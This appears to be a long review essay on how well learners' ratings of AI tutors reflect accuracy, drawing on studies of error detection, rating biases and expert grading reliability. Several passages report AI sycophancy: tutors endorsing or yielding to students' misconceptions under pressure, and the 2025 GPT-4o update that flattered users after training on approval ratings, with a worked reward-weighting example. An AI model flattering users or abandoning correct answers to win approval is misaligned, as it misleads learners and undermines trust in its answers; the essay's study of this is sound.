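In an older study, programmers' ability to spot errors fell somewhere between that of the statistics learners and that of the engineering students. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time. When explaining why they had preferred wrong answers,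 they mentioned how comprehensive and well written these were.

The 52% is now only of historical interest, because it describes the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. The programmers' behaviour is less likely to have changed, but the 39% is imprecise because it comes from only twelve people.

### Plausible errors in medicine

Whether learners notice an error depends very much on how convincing it is. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. The students answered 25 exam questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often started from true premises and drew a false conclusion.

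Solan (2026) reports in *Study* that students got 21% of the questions right without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. Students given a misleading explanation chose the option it argued for in 70% of their wrong answers, or about 64% of all their answers. Students without an explanation chose that option in 25% of their wrong answers, or about 20% of all their answers.

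On the questions with the most persuasive false explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation. On the questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. The same group of students resisted some errors much better than others, so a single detection rate for "medical students" would mean little.

Correct and misleading explanations both also made students more confident. Average confidence on a three-point scale was 1.42 without an explanation, 1.90 with a correct one and 1.92 with a misleading one. Students given misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Teng and colleagues did not ask students for a thumbs up or down, but a student who feels surer after reading an explanation has little reason to rate it badly.

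The trial probably exaggerates the danger for students who know some of the material. A score of 21% is about what guessing would give on five-option questions, so the students in the trial had very little knowledge to check the explanations against. Correct explanations hardly helped, which is odd given how readily students followed misleading ones. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less directly to a particular option.

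In their editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out that the students were unsupervised and the test was artificial. They contrast the trial with a year-long study of 372 senior medical students who used AI under experienced clinicians. In that study, students who engaged more with AI later reported better AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But these were self-reports, so they don't show whether the students caught more errors.

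### When prior knowledge protects a learner

In a study of nearly 800 people who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool, experienced doctors resisted its errors best. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when the tool was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while doctors' accuracy held steady. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than the doctors. Orson Xu, who led the study, says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence.

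Even the doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Students usually see an AI tutor's answer first too, often because they have no answer of their own when they ask.

AI errors can mislead even knowledgeable people who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free suggestions.

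Learners with more prior knowledge can also lose more when an AI is wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students each chose treatments for 15 patients. All of them received advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time, but only some saw its explanations. Seeing the explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports 4.3 and 4.6 points, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

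When the advice was wrong, the reasons given for it lowered accuracy most among competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves, by 12.4 points. This can be reconciled with the finding that knowledge protects people, because a competent student is more likely to start with the right treatment in mind and can be talked out of it, while a novice who is already wrong has no right answer to lose. A drop in accuracy therefore reflects how often people started out right as well as how badly they detect errors. The same caution applies to the drops in practice scores among Li's statistics learners, though there the people who knew least lost most.

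In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues studied an AI grader that marked programming students' written descriptions of code. When it marked a wrong description as right, higher-performing students noticed less often than lower-performing ones, possibly because they were more confident in their answers. Many students skimmed or skipped the sample answers on the screen once they saw that they had been marked right, and those who did read them seemed reluctant to admit they were wrong.

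Knowing the specific point therefore seems to matter more than general ability for spotting a tutor's mistake. A strong programming student who has misunderstood one idea will probably welcome a tutor that confirms the misunderstanding. Tiffany Li, who worked on both the statistics and the autograder studies, suggests waiting to give students chatbots until they have learned the basics, for instance when they are revising for a test. This would probably make students' ratings a better guide to accuracy, but they would have no tutor when they may need the most help.

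### Shorter answers and expressed doubt

Li's team later tested two ways of making errors easier to catch. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), one version of the chatbot gave shorter replies and another always expressed uncertainty.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, probably because the faulty step was easier to find in less text. Readers can spot a bad inference by reading closely, but a false claim still looks true in a short reply. Shorter replies did not lead learners to consult other resources more.

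Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on learning were mixed. Sounding unsure in every reply can't help learners tell which replies are wrong. It can only make them more suspicious of all replies, including those they would have learned from.

Khanna and colleagues had the AI express doubt more specifically, by giving percentages for its two preferred treatments. When the first choice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if the advice came with percentages and by 3.1 points if it named a single treatment. They think a convincing explanation resolved the doubt that the percentages had raised.

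Both designs could also change ratings without changing accuracy. For example, if approval falls after a school adds a warning to every reply, the tutor's answers may be as accurate as before.

### What a thumbs up says about accuracy

A thumbs up is evidence that an answer is true only if learners approve of true answers more often than false ones. The size of that difference determines how much a course team can infer:

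odds that an approved answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers approved ÷ share of right answers approved)

If learners approve of both kinds equally often, the fraction is 1 and their approval says nothing about accuracy. Suppose that a tutor gets 10% of its answers wrong, and that learners judge them as people did in three of the studies:

| Learners | Wrong answers they let through | Right answers they accept | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
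|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics learners (Li and colleagues) | 85% | 100% (assumed) | 8.6% |
| Programmers (Kabir and colleagues) | 39% | 100% (assumed) | 4.2% |
| Engineering students (Deutsch and Oca) | 8% | 79% | 1.1% |

The assumed figures favor the first two groups, because the share in the last column would rise if they rejected some right answers. Even so, 8.6% of the answers the statistics learners accept are wrong, only slightly below the 10% among all answers. For the engineering students, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about a ninth of the share among all answers.

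The engineering students' rejections would be less reliable than their approvals. About two thirds of the answers they rejected would be right, because this tutor gives far more right answers than wrong ones.

An ordinary thumbs up is probably weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because people in the three studies were looking for errors or had a reason to. Learners who rate an answer are usually reacting to whether they got help, and they can also be swayed by its tone, its length and whether it gave away the solution. The Michigan students approved 32% of the hints that experts failed and 65% of the rest. At those rates, if 10% of all hints were bad, about 5% of the hints with a thumbs up would be bad. But experts also failed hints for reasons other than accuracy, so these rates are only a rough guide to how students react to false hints.

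A thumbs up is the strongest evidence that an answer is accurate when the learner has tested it and can understand the result, for example by running the repaired program or putting a solution back into an equation. The top option on the Berkeley scale, "helpful, all fixed", is meant for students whose repair worked, although a working repair can still come with a false explanation. The evidence is weakest when a beginner rates a definition or an explanation that sounds plausible, as with the p-value. None of these experiments covered subjects such as history or literature, where a learner would usually have to find another source to check an answer.

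Like raw agreement, a thumbs up will look more trustworthy as tutors improve, even if learners get no better at spotting errors. If only 1% of answers are wrong, more than 99% of the answers that beginners approve of will be right. But if beginners spot errors no better than Li's participants did, they will still fail to report about 85 of every 100 errors.

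## What besides correctness raises or lowers a learner's rating?

Beginners approve of many false answers, so much of their rating must depend on things other than correctness. Some of these, such as clear advice on what to do next, are part of good help. Others, such as agreement with the student's mistake, can raise the rating of an answer that leaves the student worse off.

### Two tutors in one programming course

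The most detailed evidence comes from the Berkeley programming course, where Niousha and colleagues compared students' ratings with what each comment said and what the student did next. They used 10,235 code submissions for ten problems that the course set in both autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. About 38% of the submissions had a rating.

The course used a different tutor each year, though both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The 2024 tutor was given the problem, the code, the test results and the student's earlier attempts. The 2025 tutor also picked likely misconceptions from a list that instructors had written, and addressed them in its comment.

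Two scores summarise the language model's labels for uptake:

relevance score = sentences that influenced the student's next edit ÷ all sentences in the comment

success score = sentences the student applied correctly ÷ sentences that influenced the edit

If a student acts on four of five sentences and gets three of them right, relevance is 80% and success is 75%. Average relevance was 64 to 74% per assignment with the 2024 tutor and 81 to 86% with the 2025 tutor. Success was clearly higher with the 2025 tutor on the first two assignments, but not on the later three.

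Niousha and colleagues then estimated how the odds of a "helpful" rating changed with each feature of a comment while the others stayed the same. Four features had a statistically significant effect:

| Feature | Odds of a "helpful" rating multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The student acted on all of the comment, not none of it | 1.54 |
| The student applied all of the advice they used correctly, not none of it | 1.19 |
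| The comment gave correct, relevant guidance | 1.42 |
| The comment recognised the mistake | 0.59 |

For a comment with a 60% chance of a "helpful" rating, the first of these would raise the chance to about 70%.

The last row is surprising because teachers want a tutor to recognise mistakes. Niousha and colleagues take it to mean that students dislike comments that only identify the mistake. That makes sense in this course, where students who get a comment have just seen their code fail a test and already know something is wrong. But the tutors recognised the mistake in 94% and 98% of comments, so the estimate depends on the few comments that didn't. The effect was also much smaller, and not significant, in the model without uptake scores.

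### Does uptake matter more than good teaching?

Niousha and colleagues conclude that students' ratings are more strongly associated with uptake than with pedagogical quality. Both uptake scores were significantly associated with the ratings, while most of the pedagogical criteria were not. However, both kinds of measure predicted the ratings very poorly, and neither did better than the other.

Pseudo R-squared, the usual measure of fit here, is 0 if a model does no better than giving every comment the same chance of a "helpful" rating. It was about the same with the two uptake scores (0.0047) as with the seven teaching criteria (0.0048), and 0.0064 with both. All three models also included which tutor wrote the comment, so even these small values partly reflect a difference between the two years.

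The teaching criteria were also harder to link to the ratings. In small checks, GPT-4.1's labels matched two human graders' less closely for teaching (kappas of 0.65 and 0.44) than for uptake (0.67 to 1.00), and noisier labels make a real relationship look weaker. Most comments also met most of the criteria, which left little variation that could explain differences in ratings.

It is also unclear whether students act on a comment because they find it helpful or call it helpful because the edit worked. The top rating, "helpful, all fixed", encourages the latter by combining the two judgments. The 2025 tutor got better ratings, but it had different students, so the tutor may not be the reason for the improvement.

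The study is good evidence that students tend to prefer comments they can use. It doesn't show that uptake matters more than teaching, and none of the three models can predict what a particular student will click.

Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from how well the student's work went. In a bioinformatics course described in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), students with higher grades on an exercise and on the whole assignment tended to rate the feedback higher. A course team comparing two tutors should therefore check that the tutors' students were doing about equally well.

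### Comments that gave the answer away

Berkeley students made more correct edits when the tutor revealed the answer, which Niousha and colleagues attribute to copying. In 2024, the average success score was 67.8% when the tutor revealed the answer and 50.9% when it didn't. The gap was wider in 2025, at 79.4% and 53.0%, but the tutor revealed the answer in only 0.35% of its comments that year, so the 79.4% is based on about 25 comments.

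This is weak evidence of learning because a student who copies a line gets the same success score as one who works it out. The comments may also have dealt with different bugs. The fix for a missing bracket is easier to give away, and easier to apply, than the fix for a misunderstanding of recursion.

The Berkeley ratings don't clearly show that students reward a tutor for giving them the answer. Comments that withheld the answer had slightly lower odds of a "helpful" rating, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The 2025 tutor gave away fewer answers and still got better ratings. However, *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) describes some students who were frustrated when a software engineering tutor would not answer directly. Perhaps students mind a withheld answer less if the comment still tells them what to try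 next.

### Length, readability and praise

Longer feedback often gets better ratings, but it usually differs from shorter feedback in other ways too. Students in the bioinformatics course slightly preferred feedback from language models to feedback from teaching assistants. The models wrote more, and in particular explained why correct answers were correct. On incorrect answers, where teaching assistants have more reason to write something, students were about equally satisfied with both. This suggests that students liked getting an explanation, rather than the length itself.

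Students also complain about length. In *Generative AI in K-12 Education* (2025), students called an AI's comments on their writing wordy and repetitive, and some found the language hard to follow. One teacher said the class was "overwhelmed by the amount of feedback" and asked for much shorter comments at an 11th-grade reading level. In one group surveyed for *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), 61% of students preferred feedback from a small language model, 24% from a human and 15% from a large model. They found the small model's comments easier to read and act on.

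Long comments may also be harder to use. In a live programming course, the odds that a student's next submission was correct were roughly half as high for each extra 205 characters of AI feedback, according to *It's Complicated* (2026). But the course did not vary length at random, and a difficult bug is likely to lead to both a long comment and another failed attempt.

None of these four studies varied length while keeping the content fixed. Li's team shortened a chatbot's replies in an experiment, and this helped learners catch faulty reasoning. But that doesn't show whether people prefer shorter replies.

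Tone can raise a rating without adding any information about the subject. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) cites research in which students found feedback with praise, encouragement and emojis more helpful than neutral feedback, because it left them less angry and less demotivated. These additions also made messages longer, and students were less likely to read them to the end. A tutor that opens cheerfully could therefore get a higher rating even if the student stops reading before reaching a correction in the last sentence.

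### Confidence in the answer

It is less clear whether learners rate an AI tutor higher for sounding sure. The medical students who read AI explanations became more confident in their own answers, and the learners in Li's study accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed doubt. But these results concern belief and reliance, and a learner might believe an answer without rating it highly.

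A related experiment tested how students respond to being told that an AI is accurate. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, randomly divided 155 programming students into two groups. Both used the same GPT-4 grader, which gave written feedback on their explanations of code. One group also read how the grader worked and saw, for each question, how accurate it had been on earlier students' answers.

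On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed group rated the grader's accuracy 0.90 and the other group rated it 0.59. The informed group also rated it more helpful (0.85 against 0.66), but that difference may well be due to chance (p = 0.083). The information was true and students had good reason to use it, so their higher accuracy rating isn't necessarily a bias. But the grader was equally accurate for both groups, so a school could raise this rating by advertising its tutor's accuracy, without improving the tutor.

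### Agreement with the learner's mistake

A tutor that agrees with a student's mistake can be rated about as helpful as one that corrects it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) asked 24 machine learning novices to repair two prediction programs, each with four planted errors. They first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. The chatbot endorsed their mistaken ideas on one program and politely corrected them on the other.

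On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected them and 5% with the one that agreed with them. Yet their ratings of the two for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but in interviews 17 of the 24 students described no difference in how agreeable the chatbots were.

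Students' ratings depended on the wording of the question. Students did report more improvement in their program and more engagement with the task after using the correcting chatbot. Asking "Did your work get better?" might therefore reveal a problem that asking "Was the tutor helpful?" would not.

Two of the students show how ratings can go wrong in such cases. One rejected the correcting chatbot's sound advice about overfitting (when a program learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones) and then rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it. Another did badly with the agreeing chatbot but blamed their own uninformed questions.

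People may also mark down an assistant for being frank. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, while the version instructed to agree even at the expense of the facts scored 4.47. People were also less satisfied with the frank version. In a separate test, in which a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the frank version ended with the right answer on 82% of the questions, compared with 9% for the most agreeable version.

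The policy questions in that study had no correct answer, so its results don't show that people give lower ratings for factual corrections. The frank version may also have seemed cold, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. The two chatbots in the machine learning experiment had a similar tone, and corrections did not detectably lower approval. So the manner of a correction may matter more than the correction itself, and a tutor may be able to correct students without losing their approval, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

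AI tutors sometimes give way when students push back. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested two models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in short scripted conversations. The "student" stated a misconception and, after the tutor replied, pressed it to agree. For example, a student who gave a false definition of a p-value might say that it came from their lecture notes, or beg the tutor not to tell them they were wrong.

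The models endorsed or badly blurred the misconception in about 14% of their final replies. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to emotional appeals (18%) and Claude to misplaced technical jargon (also 18%). The true rate may be higher, because two AI judges did the first round of grading, and when people checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, they failed 10. At that rate, the total would be about 23%. Real students may press their tutors less often or less skilfully than in the scripts. The benchmark shows that tutors can yield, but because no student rated these replies, it doesn't show that yielding raises ratings.

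### A few seconds more or less

How an answer is delivered can change its rating even when the words stay the same. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer to a repeated question, with the occasions chosen at random. A fresh answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it, while a stored one usually appeared in full in under a second.

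The researchers had votes on 265 texts that appeared gradually in some votes and all at once in others. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also 12 percentage points more likely to call a text superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, when it appeared at once. Even a complaint about accuracy can therefore be partly a reaction to how the text appeared.

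A short pause before an answer may raise ratings too. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use the same model for writing and advice tasks, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful than the other two groups did, and less useful than the 9-second group did. The differences were small, at 5.8 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale for thoughtfulness. Many of those who noticed a delay assumed the AI was thinking.

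Longer waits have a drawback that ratings may not reflect. On compar:IA, answers that took longer to write won no more votes, but each doubling of the first wait reduced the share of visitors who asked a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, from about 22%. A vote compares two answers, so it can't reflect a delay that affects both.

Most of these people were not learners rating a tutor, and many of the repeated questions on compar:IA were as simple as asking for the capital of France. The effect could still lower ratings for a course that stores answers to common questions about deadlines and shows them instantly, even if the answers hadn't changed. Students may nevertheless prefer an instant answer to one that takes hours. The programming students in the study by Orgill and colleagues preferred immediate feedback from an AI grader to delayed feedback from a person.

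### Believing that the tutor is human

Students may feel differently about the same tutor if they think it is a person. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 introductory computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat, one supposedly with a human and the other with an AI. The same researcher was the tutor in both. To explain why the "AI" was so slow, the team said its replies were deliberately delayed to give students time to reflect.

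The students rated both tutors highly. Their median score for feeling connected to the tutor was 19 out of 24 with the "human" and 16 with the "AI", and the scores for enjoyment were 11 and 10 out of 12. Neither difference was significant after correcting for the four comparisons. The scores for feeling competent were the same for both tutors.

The interviews suggest the difference in connection may be real. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could truly care about them, and some found its praise artificial. Thirteen said the feedback itself felt similar. The researcher knew which part they were playing for the first ten students, which could have affected the warmth of the researcher's messages, but a check of the chat logs found no sign of this.

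Vu and colleagues also review earlier experiments on the same question. In some, people trusted feedback more when it was labeled as AI-generated, and in others they trusted it less. A fixed correction to an AI tutor's ratings for prejudice against AI would therefore be a mistake. Any such prejudice is more likely to affect answers to "Did the tutor care about you?" than answers to "Did this help you?"

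### Which of these influences are part of the help?

Some of the influences in this section are good reasons to rate an answer higher or lower, not biases. An answer fails a student who cannot read or use it, even if every sentence in it is true. The school students who could not find the main point in a long comment had a good reason to rate it lower, and an expert who gave it full marks for completeness would have missed the problem. Guidance on the next step raises both the Berkeley students' ratings and scores on the teaching rubric. Encouragement may also count as help if it keeps a discouraged student working.

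One way to sort these features is to ask whether each changes what the student can do with the answer. Plain wording and a usable next step pass this test, but agreement with a misconception fails it because it pleases the student without improving their understanding. A "human" label adds nothing to an explanation, although some students in the tutoring experiment said they worked harder when they thought a person was there.

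Gradual display is a borderline case. Voters may have preferred text that appeared bit by bit because it was easier to follow, which would be a real benefit, or because they wrongly assumed that more work had gone into it. Chen and colleagues could not tell which explained the votes. The same feature can also help one student and distract another, as the calculus assistant's long explanations may have done.

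### When approval becomes a training signal

Training a model on users' approval rewards both the real help and the biases. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

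A simple invented model shows how the balance can tip:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × accuracy score + *w* × approval score

Here *w* is the weight on approval and 1 − *w* is the weight on accuracy. Suppose a student insists on the false definition of a p-value. A reply that corrects the student scores 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a reply that agrees scores 0 and 0.9. Training then favours agreement only if *w* is above 0.71. But if the accuracy check misses the error half the time, the agreeing reply averages 0.5 for accuracy, and training favours it once *w* is above 0.56. A less reliable accuracy check therefore lowers the weight a developer can safely put on approval.

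OpenAI has not published its weights, and it changed several things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of thumbs ratings in this episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users and experts also disagreed before the launch. In a trial with a small number of users, the new model did well on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none named flattery as the problem, and the company had no specific test for it. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to block a launch over concerns like these even when trial users like the model.

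## How consistent are experts, and what do they miss?

Experts often disagree about the same answer, which limits how closely learners' ratings can agree with expert grades. If an expert's grades have a reliability of 0.3, for example, we would expect even the ratings of a learner with perfect judgement to correlate with them at only √0.3, or about 0.55.

Reliability that low is realistic. When teachers rated LearnLM-Tutor in 2024, their Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.3 (Jurenka et al.). The Michigan experts graded together, so there is no such figure for them, but two experts grading separately might not have agreed with each other much more often than students and experts did (65%).

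### Agreement varies by criterion

Some more recent figures look much better. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) recruited eight experienced maths tutors to rate 40 replies that AI, novices and expert teachers gave to primary school pupils' mistakes. Six tutors scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The average of the six scores had a reliability of about 0.8 for usefulness and for caring.

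That is the reliability of six tutors together. To find out how reliable one tutor is, we can run the Spearman-Brown formula backwards:

reliability of one = reliability of the average ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1) × reliability of the average)

With *k* = 6, the results are:

| Criterion | Average of six tutors | One tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Caring | 0.78 to 0.81 | about 0.39 |
| Sounding human | 0.58 to 0.64 | about 0.21 |

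One of these tutors is therefore only slightly more reliable than the teachers who rated LearnLM-Tutor, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures.

The tutors agreed about caring, a softer quality, nearly as well as about usefulness. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), two senior tutors also agreed well about whether 216 replies praised a pupil effectively, with a kappa of 0.76. The study's guidelines defined effective praise narrowly, as sincere, specific and directed at effort instead of ability. Perhaps experts can agree about soft criteria when there are visible signs to look for, such as a mention of the pupil's effort. It is much less obvious what to look for when judging whether a reply "sounds human".

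In *ExplainRoute* (2026), teaching assistants who rated a programming tutor's replies reached only fair agreement, even after a calibration session.

Experts can also disagree about what a learner needs. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, asked teachers whether particular moments in tutoring sessions called for more support or more challenge, and treated the majority's answer as correct. If two teachers out of three wanted more challenge, a tutor that offered support was marked wrong, even though a third of the teachers would have done the same.

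### Strict and lenient experts

Some disagreement arises because one expert is stricter than another. The many-facet Rasch model separates this severity from the quality of the answers:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = answer quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity

Here *p* is the probability that the expert says the answer meets the criterion. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when *p* is 50% and positive when *p* is higher.

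Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. A lenient expert with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 of passing the answer, or an 82% chance. A strict expert with a severity of 0.5 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance. On a harder criterion, with a difficulty of 2, their chances of passing the same answer are 38% and 18%.

If the lenient expert graded only tutor A's answers and the strict expert only tutor B's, A could look 20 points better even if the tutors were equally good. The model can't correct this unless the experts' work overlaps, because a strict expert would give good answers the same grades that a lenient expert would give worse ones. A team with little time for double grading should at least give both experts some answers from each tutor.

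In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues applied the model to CodeHelp, an AI tutor meant to help with debugging without revealing solutions. They used 249 exchanges from a large C++ course, one per student. Two experts graded every exchange on five criteria, and "partly" counted as a fail.

| Criterion | Passed by expert 1 | Passed by expert 2 | Difficulty in the model |
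|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 53% | 51% | 1.52 |
| Locates the mistake | 54% | 48% | 1.55 |
| Gives relevant guidance | 41% | 39% | 0.00 |
| Guidance is accurate | 89% | 88% | −1.58 |
| Next steps are correct | 83% | 87% | −1.49 |

The two experts' severities were −0.036 and 0.036, so neither was noticeably stricter overall. An answer with an even chance of passing would have a 50.9% chance with the first expert and a 49.1% chance with the second.

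However, a single severity figure can hide differences between criteria. The second expert was stricter about locating the mistake but more generous about next steps. The rubric may have caused part of the difference over location. It lets a reply omit the line number if the location is clear, but it also instructs graders to mark such a reply "partially".

Experts who are equally severe can still disagree about individual answers. Shin and colleagues describe the kappas as low to moderate and attribute this to the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because one verdict dominates. That may explain the results for accuracy and next steps, where the experts passed more than 80% of the replies, but it can't explain those for the other three criteria, where pass rates were between 39% and 54%. A low or moderate kappa on those criteria means that the experts disagreed about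 a good share of the replies. The paper doesn't report a separate kappa for each criterion, so we can't tell whether experts agree more about accuracy than about guidance.

The difficulties in the last column are also hard to reconcile with the grades. According to the model, recognising and locating the mistake were the hardest criteria to meet, but both experts passed fewer replies for guidance. The two rankings should match because both experts graded everything. The model adjusts for whether the student supplied enough information, but not by enough to reverse the order. The pass rates are the safer guide until someone explains the difference. On either measure, CodeHelp's advice was usually accurate but often failed to address the student's actual mistake, so a team that graded only accuracy would have missed its main weakness.

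### What beginners find hard

Experts can misjudge what beginners find hard because they no longer notice steps that once took them effort. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino described this "expert blind spot" in 2003. They found that trainee teachers who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think pupils must master equations before they can solve word problems, although pupils' results don't follow that order.

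The programming teacher in the invented example about negative numbers may have had this blind spot, because choosing a starting value is trivial for someone who has written many such functions.

Experts also find it hard to explain what they do. Cho and colleagues tested two sets of advice for novice tutors. One was a three-step procedure that earlier researchers had written after interviewing four expert tutors. GPT-4o generated the other from 320 tutoring exchanges that included replies by experts. Novices who received GPT-4o's advice wrote better replies to pupils' mistakes, by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

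The improvement was mainly in caring, with no significant difference in usefulness. In GPT-4o's advice, the first step for novices was to acknowledge the pupil's effort. The procedure from the interviews included encouragement only as one option in a long list, perhaps because the experts gave it without thinking. GPT-4o also scored the replies, which might have biased the scores towards its own advice, but scores from xAI's Grok showed a similar pattern. Experts who write a rubric from memory could leave out part of their own good practice in the same way.

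One expert's view of a good answer may not match other teachers' views either. Van Mullem and colleagues had a language model score course staff's replies to students against a single expert's reference answers, and the replies averaged only 2.9 out of 5. Busy staff had probably left out some details, and some may also have chosen to teach a different point.

### What the transcript leaves out

An expert who reads a saved answer often doesn't know or doesn't consider what the learner had already tried or wanted to know, as with the Michigan hint about the file path.

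*ExplainRoute* compared several versions of a programming tutor, one of which wrote its replies without an estimate of what the learner understood. An AI judge gave that version an average of 2.82, but teaching assistants gave it 3.92. The assistants may have been satisfied with any sensible reply, whether or not it suited the learner, or the judge may have been too harsh. We can't tell which from the grades, because neither could ask the learner.

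In one case from the same study, the reply gave a clear next step without revealing the answer, but the assistants had doubts about its diagnosis of the learner's problem. A single overall grade would have hidden those doubts, so separate grades for the diagnosis and the advice are useful here.

More context would help experts, but only if the student provided it. The CodeHelp experts thought about 5% of students had given too little information for a meaningful reply. The software had already rejected requests it classified as too vague, so the share among all requests was probably higher.

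### First impressions, AI authorship and teaching style

A good feature of an answer can raise an expert's grades for its other features, which psychologists call a halo effect. A lecturer who admires how clearly an answer explains p-values might also grade its guidance generously. Direct evidence of this in expert grading of AI tutors is scarce. The Rasch model doesn't solve the problem, because if the same feature impresses both experts, the higher grades raise the model's estimate of the answer's quality. A team could test for a halo effect by varying only the tone of some answers and checking whether their accuracy grades change.

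Experts may also grade an answer differently if they think AI wrote it. Even in blind comparisons, such as those in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, style may reveal the author. Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 185 programming students at an Indian university, reported in *Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback*. The AI's feedback averaged 129 words per faulty program, while teaching assistants without AI help averaged 13. An expert could often guess the author from that difference in length alone.

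The guess could also be wrong. Two of the assistants who were supposed to work without AI sent some faultless replies of 250 to 300 words, and Ahmed and colleagues suspect these two of using ChatGPT. The trial didn't test whether experts favour or penalise AI. A direct test would randomly label the same answers "AI" or "human".

Experts may also be biased towards a teaching style, though those in the trial did not always prefer the same one. For the easier of two exercises, some students received direct hints from the AI and others received Socratic hints, which ask questions that lead towards the answer. Experts rated the Socratic hints as more accurate and more helpful, while students slightly preferred the direct ones. On the harder exercise, where teaching assistants reviewed the AI's drafts, experts preferred the feedback that had started from direct drafts.

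A rubric can also impose a teaching style. Cho and colleagues took an existing definition of a useful reply and added that the reply should guide pupils to correct themselves, "rather than directly providing the answer". Under this definition, a tutor has to mark down replies that give a full solution, even if the tutor believes beginners should see one. Rules like this probably make experts agree more, but some of that agreement comes from the rule rather than their own judgement.

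### When experts check an AI's work

Many schools plan to have a teacher check what the AI writes, but a teacher who starts from an AI draft may leave its mistakes in place. On the harder exercise in Ahmed and colleagues' trial, some teaching assistants received AI drafts that they could approve, edit or delete. About 9% of the AI's feedback contained hallucinations, defined as statements that were wrong and misleading. No assistant deleted any of the AI's text, and only one edited it. The assistants weren't simply approving the drafts, though, since they added their own comments to 83% of the replies.

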